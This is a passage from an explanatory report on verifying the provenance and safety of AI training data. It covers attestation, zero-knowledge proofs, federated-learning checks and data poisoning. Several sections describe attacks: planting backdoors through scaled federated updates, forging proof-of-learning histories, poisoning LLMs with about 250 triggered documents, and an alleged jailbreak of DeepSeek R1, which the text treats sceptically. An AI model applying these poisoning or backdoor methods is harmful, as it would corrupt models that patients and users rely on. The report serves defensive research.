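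A verifier can combine several such attestations. One might link a model to its dataset, another might give the proportion of women in that dataset, and a third might give the model's accuracy on a particular test set. The second means little without the first, because a trainer could measure a balanced dataset and train on a different one.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this approach to a whole pipeline. Each step runs in a TEE, next to a program that hashes every file going in or out. When the step ends, that program signs a record with a key generated in the TEE. The record includes the hashes of the records for the step's inputs, so a verifier can trace the finished model back to the original data. An append-only public log stores the records.

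In preliminary tests, which included further training of the language model BERT, this slowed training by less than 8%. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail has since shown that someone with physical access to the server can steal attestation keys, so these assumptions are hard to defend when the server's owner is the suspect.

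### VerifiableFL: attestation without secrecy

The hospitals could also use *federated learning*, which would let them keep their scans on site. Each hospital would train a copy of the model on its own scans and send only the changed weights to a central server. The server would average the three versions and send the result back for another round. However, hospital A would have to trust that hospitals B and C trained honestly in every round. An attestation from the start of the run would not show whether hospital B skipped a cleaning step in round seven.

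*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd et al., 2024) argues that ordinary TEEs suit this problem poorly because their attestations depend on keeping secrets. If a side channel leaks a key that attestation relies on, an attacker can forge evidence about the computation. The paper proposes an *exclave*, which protects the integrity of code and data but not their secrecy. Its operator can read everything inside but cannot forge anything. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. This suits the hospitals, since each would be processing its own scans.

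After every step, the exclave signs a record with three parts, which can be written as

*r* = (*in*, *code*, *out*).

Each part consists of hashes. The auditor collects all the records and links step *y* to an earlier step *x* whenever one of the hashes in *out*ₓ also appears in *in*ᵧ. The links form a graph of how data flowed through the whole training run, and different kinds of cheating leave different traces in it:

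- If somebody alters an update on its way to the server, the hashes no longer match and a link is missing.
- If the server ignores hospital C, the graph has the wrong shape.
- If hospital B changes its dataset between rounds, the dataset's Merkle root changes.
- If hospital B skips the cleaning step, the root of its training data is not among the outputs of that step.

The auditor can check all this without seeing a scan.

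In tests with four data providers, training was just under 10% slower than unprotected training for the language model GPT-2 and 11% slower for a small image network. With ordinary TEEs, the slowdowns were 4% and 7%. Checking simulated records from 100 participants over 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds. Read throughput from the protected disk was 62% lower, but the results for complete training runs already include that delay.

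Exclaves need changes to AMD's firmware that only AMD can make. Guo and colleagues therefore imitated the security processor in software, which gives slightly weaker protection. Nobody has yet tested the full design on real hardware. They also assume that no attacker will physically extract the signing key, and they don't try to detect data poisoned before training. They can show that every participant ran an agreed poison filter, but not that the filter caught anything.

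### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware or the operator. The trainer first commits to a dataset *D* and a model *M*, then proves that

*M* = Train(*D*),

where Train is an agreed training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to models built from decision trees, sets out three requirements. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. A trainer who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that fit the equation. And the proof reveals nothing about either of them beyond the commitments.

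For a neural network, the trainer has to prove a long series of small updates. In the simplest case, each update has the form

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *ηg*ₜ.

Here *θ*ₜ is the weights after *t* steps, and *η* controls the step size. The gradient *g*ₜ measures how the error on the current batch of examples changes with each weight. The trainer translates this arithmetic into a large system of equations and proves that the numbers satisfy all of them. The trainer also proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that each step begins with the weights the previous step produced. The separate proofs can then be compressed into one.

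The equations use whole numbers instead of the usual rounded decimals, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. However, the amount of computation required is enormous.

Sanjam Garg and colleagues built an early version in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight for each feature of the data. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), one pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 features took 72 seconds, including the proof, which was 350 megabytes. Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, handles neural networks. In a test on an image network with 10 million parameters, the proof was under two megabytes, but proving a single training step took about 15 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

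Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce the work by proving only *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. They use LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They report that proving each step takes 16.8 seconds, or 31.2 seconds with twice as many added weights. The final proof is about four megabytes, and a laptop can check it in under 0.2 seconds. One of their datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at their batch size of 64. Proving those steps one after another would take nearly 15 hours with the smaller set of added weights.

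The proof can also show that the data met a limit, such as no more than 5% medical examples, without revealing which examples the trainer used. The proof requires approximations that make the model slightly worse. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by 2% to 3%.

These results are best treated as provisional. The description of the experimental setup omits the original model's name and size, so the times are hard to compare with Kaizen's. The reported proof for one pass through the data covers 10,000 steps, over three times as many as one pass would take with that dataset and batch size. The text also says looser approximations cut proving time by 10.8%, but the corresponding table shows a cut of about 20%.

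*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) certifies the outcome of training by proving one forward pass, in which the model computes its outputs once, rather than proving each training step. The proving work therefore doesn't grow with the length of training, and the tested models have about 100 times as many parameters as the largest in the earlier work used for comparison. But the training steps link the dataset to the weights, and the proof doesn't cover them. It is therefore weaker evidence on the hospitals' question than a proof of every update would be.

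### Repeating part of the training

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach called *Proof-of-Learning*. During training, the trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, and records which examples come next. A verifier later picks some stretches between checkpoints and repeats them. Write *W* for the checkpoint the trainer saved at the end of a stretch and *W*′ for the weights the verifier gets. The verifier accepts if

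distance(*W*, *W*′) ≤ *δ*.

The tolerance *δ* allows for rounding differences between machines, but a cheater can also exploit it. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how somebody who has a finished model could invent a training history for it. The attacker makes up a series of checkpoints that ends at the model, then slightly alters the training examples until repeating each stretch of training gives a result within the tolerance. This can take less computation than real training. A year later, Congyu Fang and colleagues exploited the fact that the verifier saves work by repeating only the stretches where the weights changed most, which lets an attacker hide false stretches among the others. Guo and colleagues mention such attacks as a reason for using hardware instead.

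If the hospitals fix the dataset's Merkle root before training, the provider cannot later alter the examples to fit a false training history. This stops Zhang's attack in its original form, but it does not remove the tolerance.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to remove the tolerance. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary and then rounds. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that another machine might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded the number. An auditor who follows these records gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of GPU, so a mismatch is again evidence of tampering. The method worked for GPT-2 and for an image network with 23 million parameters. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore overstate the problem when they call training inherently non-reproducible,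 although nobody has shown that the method works for the largest models.

The auditor must see the data and repeat the work. In one of the comparisons, training took 11 seconds and auditing took 13.5. The hospitals would need an auditor that all three trust with their scans, and that auditor would need nearly as many computers as the cloud provider.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud looked for a test that requires less repetition. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), they define a *proof of training data* as any procedure that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their procedure relies on models temporarily memorising the data they were just trained on. Suppose the provider claims to have used 10,000 of hospital C's scans between checkpoints 40 and 41. The verifier measures the model's error on those scans at both checkpoints.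 If the claim is true, the error should fall more sharply than it does for scans from other parts of training. The verifier only has to run the model, which takes much less computation than training it.

The trainer also has to commit to a random seed that determines the order of the examples before training starts. Otherwise, the trainer could choose an order that produces a particular effect. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that changing the order alone can plant a backdoor, even if every example is clean.

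Choi and colleagues' tests caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known at the time, but they are better at exposing large frauds than small additions. The memorisation test checks for traces of the examples on the trainer's list, so it could miss a few hundred others that the trainer left off. Repeating random stretches of training would help only if the verifier chose a stretch in which the trainer cheated. If the verifier repeats five of 100 stretches, a trainer who cheated in one has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

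### Did the trainer use anything else?

Showing that the provider used every scan in the pool is easier than showing that it used nothing else. Suppose it trains on all 1,048,576 scans, collects the evidence, and then trains the model for another ten minutes on 500 images that plant a backdoor. The evidence is all true, but it describes the model before the extra training.

The hospitals can catch this by comparing the hash of the file they received with the hash in the evidence. To rule out unlisted data altogether, the evidence must start from known weights, end at exactly the delivered file, and cover every step in between. The four methods meet this condition to different degrees:

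| Evidence | Who or what the verifier trusts | Reported cost | When it excludes unlisted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | The signer and the training platform | About 0.4 seconds per run (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | If the platform controls and records every input |
| Attested data flow | The hardware and the reviewed programs | Under 8% (Spoczynski and colleagues) to under 12% (Guo and colleagues) slower training | If the programs read only the inputs they record |
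| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the proof software | 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step (Akgül and colleagues) | Between the committed starting weights and the final ones |
| Recomputation | An auditor who may see the data | About as much as training (*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*) | If the auditor repeats every step exactly |

The starting weights are a common weak point, because most organisations fine-tune a large model that somebody else has released instead of training their own. In Akgül and colleagues' proof, the original model appears only as a hash, so the proof does not cover the data used to train it. If the hospitals started from a model with a backdoor, the backdoor could survive fine-tuning, and they would still have a valid proof that the fine-tuning used only approved scans. To cover the original model's training data,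 they would need similar evidence from its developer, and few developers offer any.

A trainer can also influence the result by choosing among several honest runs. Guo and colleagues define their record as proof that at least one run of the program turned these inputs into this output. The trainer could therefore run the program 1,000 times with different random seeds and deliver the model it likes best. Requiring the trainer to commit to a single seed beforehand prevents this.

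If nobody collected evidence during training, later tests on the model are a poor substitute. *Membership inference* uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. Akgül and colleagues cite research which found that such tests cannot reliably confirm or refute this for large models. Anvith Thudi and colleagues gave one reason in 2022. A trainer can often replace a batch that contains the record with one that doesn't, and the weights will change in almost the same way. The trainer could then present a plausible training history in which the record never appears.

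Even complete evidence about a dataset may not cover everything that shaped it. Suppose hospital A's radiologists let an older AI model label 50,000 scans. The new model learns to imitate the older one's judgements, including its mistakes. The older model's training data has then influenced the new model, although none of it is in the hospitals' Merkle tree. To trace that influence, the hospitals would have to record which model produced each label and find out what its developers had trained it on. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar dependence in *distillation*, where developers deliberately train a small model on a larger one's outputs.

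## How can data be checked when it must stay secret?

An operator who cannot read the hospitals' records cannot tell which ones are bad. The encryption that hides patients' names from the cloud provider also hides hospital B's 2,048 flipped labels.

Federated learning makes this worse, because the server receives only each hospital's *update* (the change in the model's weights), not the scans. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstructed private training data even from these updates. Many systems therefore add *secure aggregation*, which lets the server see only the sum of all the updates.

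### How secure aggregation hides the culprit

Suppose each hospital's update is the single number 1. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 72, they send

- A: 1 + 40 + 15 = 56
- B: 1 − 40 + 72 = 33
- C: 1 − 15 − 72 = −86

The random numbers cancel, and the total is 3. Real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large number, which makes each masked update look completely random. They also let the remaining participants remove the leftover masks if someone drops out.

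Three participants are too few for much privacy, because B and C could subtract their updates from the total and recover A's. According to *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), practical systems need at least 100 to 10,000 participants, depending on the application.

Suppose seven more hospitals join. Nine of the ten send an update of 1, and the tenth sends 1,000. The sum is 1,009, so the mean rises from 1 to 100.9. The operator can see that something is wrong but cannot tell which hospital caused it. If the tenth hospital had sent 3, the mean would be 1.2 and probably nobody would notice.

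Lycklama and colleagues showed that such exaggeration works on real models. In one test, the server combined updates from 30 participants to train a model that reads handwritten digits. One participant trained its copy to read sevens as ones, multiplied its update by 30, and planted this backdoor in the shared model in a single round.

### Bounding each update

Suppose every hospital must attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update lies between −2 and 2. The tenth hospital cannot produce one for 1,000. The most it can send is 2, which gives a mean of 1.1. It can also send −2, which lowers the mean to 0.7. That update works against the other nine hospitals, but it passes because the proof covers only its size.

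A real update is a list of thousands or millions of numbers, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ. An *L∞ bound* limits the largest of them, ignoring minus signs. An *L₂ bound* limits their combined size:

√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²) ≤ *B*.

For the update (3, 4), the largest number is 4 and the combined size is 5.

If the bound *B* is too high, an attacker has room to exaggerate, but if it is too low, honest participants have to shrink their updates and training slows down. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so a fixed bound becomes looser over time. Lycklama and colleagues had good results with 1.5 times the median of the update sizes that participants report, because a few participants can't move the median far by lying.

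With a suitable bound, the one-round attack failed. An attacker who took part in every round also failed to plant a backdoor for common images, but succeeded with rare ones. For example, after 75 rounds the model read half of the European sevens, which have a bar through them, as ones. Honest participants have few examples of a rare image, so their updates do little to correct the model. Training normally on mislabelled pictures, without manipulating the update, also worked, though sometimes less well.

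Lycklama and colleagues still consider bounds worthwhile because a large service picks participants at random from hundreds of thousands of devices, so it would rarely pick the same attacker many times. This argument does not apply to the hospitals, which take part in every round. A corrupt hospital could teach the model to miss a rare form of pneumonia while keeping every update within the bound.

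### Prio: several servers check a secret together

In *Prio*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) described a way to check private values split among several servers. They designed it mainly for computing statistics, such as how many users of a health app have a certain condition.

Each participant splits its value into random *shares*, one per server. Say the value is 1, there are three servers, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The participant picks 37 and 88 at random and chooses 78 as the third share, because 37 + 88 + 78 = 203, which leaves a remainder of 1. Any two shares reveal nothing about the value. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all participants, and adding the servers' totals gives the sum of the participants' values.

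To stop someone from submitting 1,000 as a yes-or-no answer, the servers need to know that each value *x* is 0 or 1. That is the case exactly when

*x* × (*x* − 1) = 0.

Servers can add shares without communicating, but multiplying them is harder, so the participant does most of that work:

1. The participant carries out every multiplication in the check and sends the servers shares of the results.
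2. The numbers going into the multiplications define two polynomials, *f* and *g*, and the claimed results define a third, *h*. If all the results are right, *f* × *g* = *h*.
3. The servers pick a random point *r* and use their shares to test whether *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*) = *h*(*r*). A single false result makes the two sides different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points.
4. The servers combine their shares of the check's final output. If the value passed, they add its shares to their totals.

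With *M* multiplications and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, cheating goes undetected with probability at most (2*M* + 1)/*p*, which is negligible if *p* is about 128 bits long.

Prio can express any check that reduces to additions and multiplications, such as whether a number is within a range, whether exactly one box is ticked, or whether the second number is the square of the first. On five servers around the world, it was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, whereas conventional zero-knowledge proofs were 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, each participant needed 26 milliseconds of computation.

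Prio keeps the values secret if at least one server is honest, but its checks are reliable only if all the servers are honest. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, points out the same weakness in several of Prio's successors. Companies have also struggled to arrange independent servers, even with an outside non-profit as the second operator, according to Lycklama and colleagues.

In an example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, a range check that permits speeds from 0 to 200 km/h prevents a car from reporting 100,000 km/h, but a faulty car can still report a wrong speed within that range.

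### RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN: checks with one server

RoFL needs only one server. Each participant makes a cryptographic commitment to every number in its update, which fixes the number without revealing it. These commitments can be combined into a commitment to the sum, so the server can check that the masks cancelled properly. Each participant also sends zero-knowledge proofs that its committed numbers stay within an L∞ or L₂ bound. The server discards an update whose proof fails. If the masks don't cancel, the server has to abandon the round and try again with other participants.

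For a model with 262,000 parameters, producing the proofs took 154 seconds on a fast machine and about eight minutes on a slow one. With an L∞ bound, each participant sent 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. To save time, the server can wait for the commitments and then request proofs for only a random selection of the numbers. This cut the time on the fast machine to nine seconds.

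The shortcut assumes that a harmful update breaks the bound in at least 0.5% of its numbers. Lycklama and colleagues think an attack that changes fewer would have to be extremely sophisticated. Bell and colleagues disagree, and criticise a similar shortcut in another system because changing one or a few numbers by a large amount can corrupt a model. A hospital that fears a determined attacker should use the full check.

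*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adapts Prio's proofs to a single server by having the participants check one another. Each participant splits its update and its proof into shares for the others, and the server coordinates the checking. The shares contain enough redundancy to correct false answers from dishonest checkers. The method tolerates fewer than ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋ dishonest participants out of *n*, so a group of ten hospitals could tolerate two. It also removes bad updates and continues with the rest, so a single attacker can't prevent training by submitting a bad update each round.

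EIFFeL accepts any public check that reduces to additions and multiplications, so it can check more than size. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) describes one such check, though it uses a different proof system. The server trains a reference model on its own clean data, and each participant proves that its model is close to the reference in both size and direction. A check on direction would have caught the tenth hospital's −2. But the server needs trustworthy data, and an honest hospital with unusual patients might fail the check.

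With 100 participants, EIFFeL trained a digit-reading model in 2.4 seconds per round. Although 10% of the participants were malicious, the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. The drawback is that participants have to send one another a lot of data.

ACORN, developed mainly at Google, reduces that amount. A participant commits to its whole update with a single 256-bit value, instead of one commitment per number, and proves the bound for the whole list at once. ACORN can check L∞ and L₂ bounds, or that a list contains only zeros and at most a given number of ones. A laptop needs less than 80 seconds to prove an L∞ bound for 250,000 numbers.

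The basic version, ACORN-detect, notices cheating but then has to stop. In ACORN-robust, pairs of participants commit to the masks they share. If the two commitments differ, the server can find the cheat and exclude that update. Bell and colleagues compared how much each participant has to send when 100 participants contribute 10,000 numbers each:

| Design | Data per participant | Effect of an invalid update |
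|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31 KB | Enters the sum |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 45 KB | Enters the sum |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB (extrapolated) | Can stop the round |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | Removed |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | Stops the round |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | Removed |

ACORN-robust keeps traffic low but needs many rounds of messages, typically nine to 13 for 1,000 participants. In every round, the server has to wait for slow participants, and more participants drop out. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cuts this to three rounds. Participants encrypt their updates with short keys, and a randomly chosen committee helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Participants prove that they did their part correctly, and the server leaves out anyone whose proof fails.

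Ma and colleagues estimate that Armadillo takes about 1.6 times as much computation per participant as ACORN-robust but finishes up to 8.9 times faster. They had to estimate ACORN-robust's performance because its developers never implemented it. For an update of about 16,000 numbers, the proofs take a participant roughly 15 seconds. Ma and colleagues tested no larger updates and exclude large language models; even GPT-2 has thousands of times as many parameters.

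Armadillo checks only L∞ and L₂ bounds. A variant of *OPA* (2024), another aggregation protocol, is stricter and requires every update to consist of zeros and ones, so no participant can add more than 1 to any total. A malicious participant can still choose which totals to raise.

### Running an agreed check inside a TEE

None of the proofs on updates check the records themselves. An attested program can check them for duplicates and unknown labels, and in federated learning each hospital could run it on its own premises just before training. Nobody would have to translate the check into additions and multiplications.

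Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, describe such a system. It works as follows:

1. Each participant computes a Merkle root of its dataset, and the root becomes part of what the hardware attests.
2. The participants and the central server exchange attestations whenever they connect. Each accepts the connection only if the other is running an approved program with approved settings.
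3. The program compares every block of data it reads with the Merkle tree, then cleans the data and trains on it as agreed.
4. It sends the update over an encrypted connection to the server's TEE, which combines the updates. The server's operator sees only the finished model.

In a first test on small images, this method reduced training speed by 5%. The Merkle checks alone slowed reading from disk by up to 40%, but training spends most of its time on arithmetic. Guo and colleagues call these results preliminary.

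They also state that participants can still supply bad data despite the commitments. The commitments only prevent a participant from changing its dataset during training in response to how the model develops. An attacker therefore has to prepare poisoned data that works whatever the other hospitals contribute, which is harder.

The hardware gives weaker assurance here than in a rented data centre, because each hospital would own the machine that is supposed to check its work. Guo and colleagues claim that a TEE protects the integrity of a computation even if side channels leak data. The claim fails if the leaked data includes an attestation key. VerifiableFL's redesigned hardware addresses this problem. A hospital with the equipment used in TEE.fail could try to steal such a key from its own server. The cryptographic proofs avoid this risk, since they don't rely on the participant's hardware.

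A TEE can also report a statistic about a dataset without revealing the records. Duddu and colleagues' Laminator, for example, does this for the proportion of women. Other hospitals could use such a report to check whether hospital B's patients resemble their own, or whether hospital B has enough pneumonia cases to be useful.

### What the checker learns, and who chooses the check

In most of these designs, the checker learns whether each participant passed, plus the total, and even that can reveal private information. Suppose hospital A attests on Monday that its dataset includes 40 patients with HIV, and on Tuesday, after adding one patient's scans, that it includes 41. Anyone who knows whose scans were added can tell that this patient has HIV. The hospital can reduce the risk by attesting rounded figures or by limiting how often it answers.

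The server's operator usually chooses the check. In EIFFeL, the operator has to publish it, so participants can read it and refuse to take part if it requires too much. Attackers can read it too. This matters little for a size bound, which limits even those who know it, but it would undermine a filter that detects particular signs of cheating. Prio has a variant that keeps the check secret from participants, but they then have to trust the servers to follow the protocol, since a malicious server could learn their private values.

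With a TEE, the participants have to agree on the program, including how much unusual data it allows. The bounds fail against attacks on rare images because a model must be able to learn from rare examples. If the hospitals rejected everything unusual, they would exclude the attacker, but perhaps also the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

A proved property also doesn't show that the records are true. Suppose 30% of the pooled scans had the label "pneumonia" before the technician at hospital B changed 2,048 labels. An attested program would then accurately report 29.8%. If the technician had flipped 1,024 labels in each direction, the proportion would still be exactly 30%. A hospital could even invent all its patients and give them whatever mix of ages and diagnoses the other hospitals expect.

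Inventing patients is harder if the agreed program accepts only labels signed by a radiologist, because the hospital would then need a radiologist to sign for the invented patients.

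## How can one tell whether genuine data is correct and safe to train on?

A signed, unchanged label can still be wrong if the radiologist misread the scan or took a bribe. Somebody has to examine the data to find out, and they must look more closely if a small amount of bad data can spoil a model.

### How many bad records are enough?

Researchers used to measure poisoning mostly as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than an attacker could easily plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage determines whether an attack succeeds. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used more text for larger models, with more than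 20 times as much for the largest as for the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack succeeds if the model produces gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger and writes normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

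The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment, they taught an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Gibberish is a fairly mild harm. Anthropic, which took part in the study, gives a more worrying example, a trigger that makes a model leak sensitive data, but the study did not test this. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. 13 billion parameters is also small next to the 671 billion of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

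False facts in training data can harm a model even without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that chose its assistant by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

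Results from 2026 suggest that the percentage of poisoned training data does matter for some kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies general quality, measured by how much worse a model predicts clean text as that percentage grows. The relationship changes with model size and training length, so no single percentage is safe for every model.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the percentage of poisoned text was fixed, the bias was about equally strong in small and large models. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the bias from the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept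 less than 15%. This is somewhat reassuring about large models, but a bias towards a company may fade more easily than a hidden trigger, because clean text never contradicts the trigger.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Suppose 30% of the hospitals' 1,048,576 scans show pneumonia. If the technician at hospital B picked 2,048 of those at random and labelled them "clear", only 0.65% of the pneumonia cases would have the wrong label, and the model would probably still learn to recognise pneumonia. But if the technician picked them all from a rare form with only 3,000 scans, 68% of that form's scans would be labelled "clear", and the model would learn to miss it.

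### Did a public text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

People often cite one case as poisoning outside the laboratory. A jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, in a public GitHub repository. In early 2025, a prompt that mentioned him by name and told the model to free itself got R1 to drop its restrictions, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded in *Poison in the Pipeline* that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training. Their post appeared on the blog of 0DIN, which rewards people for finding flaws in AI models.

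Their evidence is that the prompt worked. They did not examine R1's training data, try the same prompt with an invented name, or compare R1 with a model trained without the repository. HiddenLayer also found R1 vulnerable to known jailbreak techniques, and *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports weak safeguards in models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A successful jailbreak is therefore poor evidence of poisoning. Even if the repository was in R1's training data, R1 might only have learned who Pliny was and what he wanted, as it learned about other public figures.

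In a similar case from the same weeks, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. He said he had used the model's search tool to feed it text he had put online months earlier. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks called this indirect prompt injection. He added that it would be data poisoning if the model had been trained on that text.

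Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the 0DIN post. The experiments by Souly and colleagues make such an attack plausible, but nobody has shown that this one happened.

### Checking records against rules and other sources

The easiest checks are rules about format and range. For example, a program can confirm that no patient is 200 years old or had a scan before birth. These rules find only impossible values, so the technician's labels pass.

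Comparing data with a second source can reveal values that are possible but false. Hospital B could compare each label with the radiologist's written report, the pharmacy's antibiotic records and the discharge diagnosis. If the technician changed only the label database, many of the 2,048 scans would be labeled "clear" but have a report describing pneumonia.

Comparing sources works only if they are independent. If a program had extracted the labels from the written reports, the two would agree even where the radiologist was wrong. Similarly, ten web pages may repeat a claim because nine copied it from the first.

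Alber and colleagues built a comparison of this kind for medical text. It screens a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and it caught 91.9% of harmful content. According to the review, its precision was 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. A developer could run a similar check on training text, but it couldn't verify claims about drugs missing from the graph, and the graph would need updating when medical advice changes.

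### Labelling the scans twice

If no independent record exists, a second radiologist can label the scans without seeing the first label, and a third can decide where the two disagree. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of scans on which they agree, but some agreement is due to chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of scans on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If both label 30% of scans as pneumonia, *p*ₑ is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. If they agree on 94% of scans, *κ* is about 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A high value shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct, because two radiologists who trained under the same teacher may make the same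 mistake.

At one minute per scan, a second reading of the whole pool to check the labels would take one radiologist about 17,500 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. The hospitals would have to check a sample instead.

Checking a sample can also show whether one hospital's labels are worse than another's. Suppose hospital B supplied 350,000 of the scans and radiologists everywhere mislabel 2%. The technician's changes would raise hospital B's error rate to about 2.6%. The hospitals would need second readings of about 10,000 scans from each of hospitals A and B to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. That would take over 300 hours and show only that hospital B's labels are worse. The best clue to fraud would be that the extra errors all change "pneumonia" to "clear", since honest errors usually occur in both directions.

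### Duplicates, outliers and content filters

Programs can search a whole dataset for suspicious records without knowing which labels are right. Removing duplicates is routine, because a text that appears 500 times has far more influence than one that appears once. Deduplication stops an attacker who posts the same passage everywhere, but not one who varies the surrounding text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a deduplication filter removed none of the poisoned pages that reached it.

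Outlier detection converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its content, then looks for records that lie far from the rest or form a small, separate group. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results for one such method, CUBE, and suggests that it would work best when the poisoned records are very similar to each other.

The technician's scans would not stand out this way, since each one is an ordinary X-ray of a patient with pneumonia and only its combination with the label is odd. The hospitals could train a model on the scans from A and C, then list the scans from B where the model's prediction differs from the label with high confidence. That list would include many of the altered labels, along with honest labeling mistakes and scans the model gets wrong.

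Developers of language models rely heavily on content filters, which remove pages that look like junk. Graf and colleagues measured how many poisoned pages get through. They inserted short questions and answers in place of readers' comments on archived web pages, then ran the text through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Rules about length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. The overall share was

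0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%.

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time. The filters treated poisoned and ordinary comments similarly, and would have removed most of the poisoned pages they caught even without the poison. Graf and colleagues estimate that to place 250 documents in the final dataset, an attacker would need to post on 100,000 to 1 million pages, which automated commenting software can do.

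Filters that search specifically for poison do better against crude attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two of them on a dataset in which the unusual word "BadMagick" served as a trigger. The first filter compared word frequencies with those in ordinary text, and it caught every poisoned record and flagged no others. The second used a language model as a judge, and it also caught every poisoned record but wrongly flagged 6% of the others. On a dataset with no poison, the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of records and the judge flagged 7.8%.

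Those false alarms matter because bad records are rare. Suppose a filter catches all 2,048 altered labels in the hospitals' pool and wrongly flags just 1% of the other 1,046,528 scans. It flags

0.01 × 1,046,528 ≈ 10,465

good scans, so only 16% of the 12,513 scans on its list are bad. If a radiologist spends a minute on each, checking the list takes about 209 hours, which is feasible. For web text it is not. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, the same filter flags a million harmless ones.

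A developer can skip the review and discard everything on the list. Losing 1% of the good scans at random would do little harm, but filters tend to flag unusual records, so the discarded scans might include most of those from children.

### Testing the trained model

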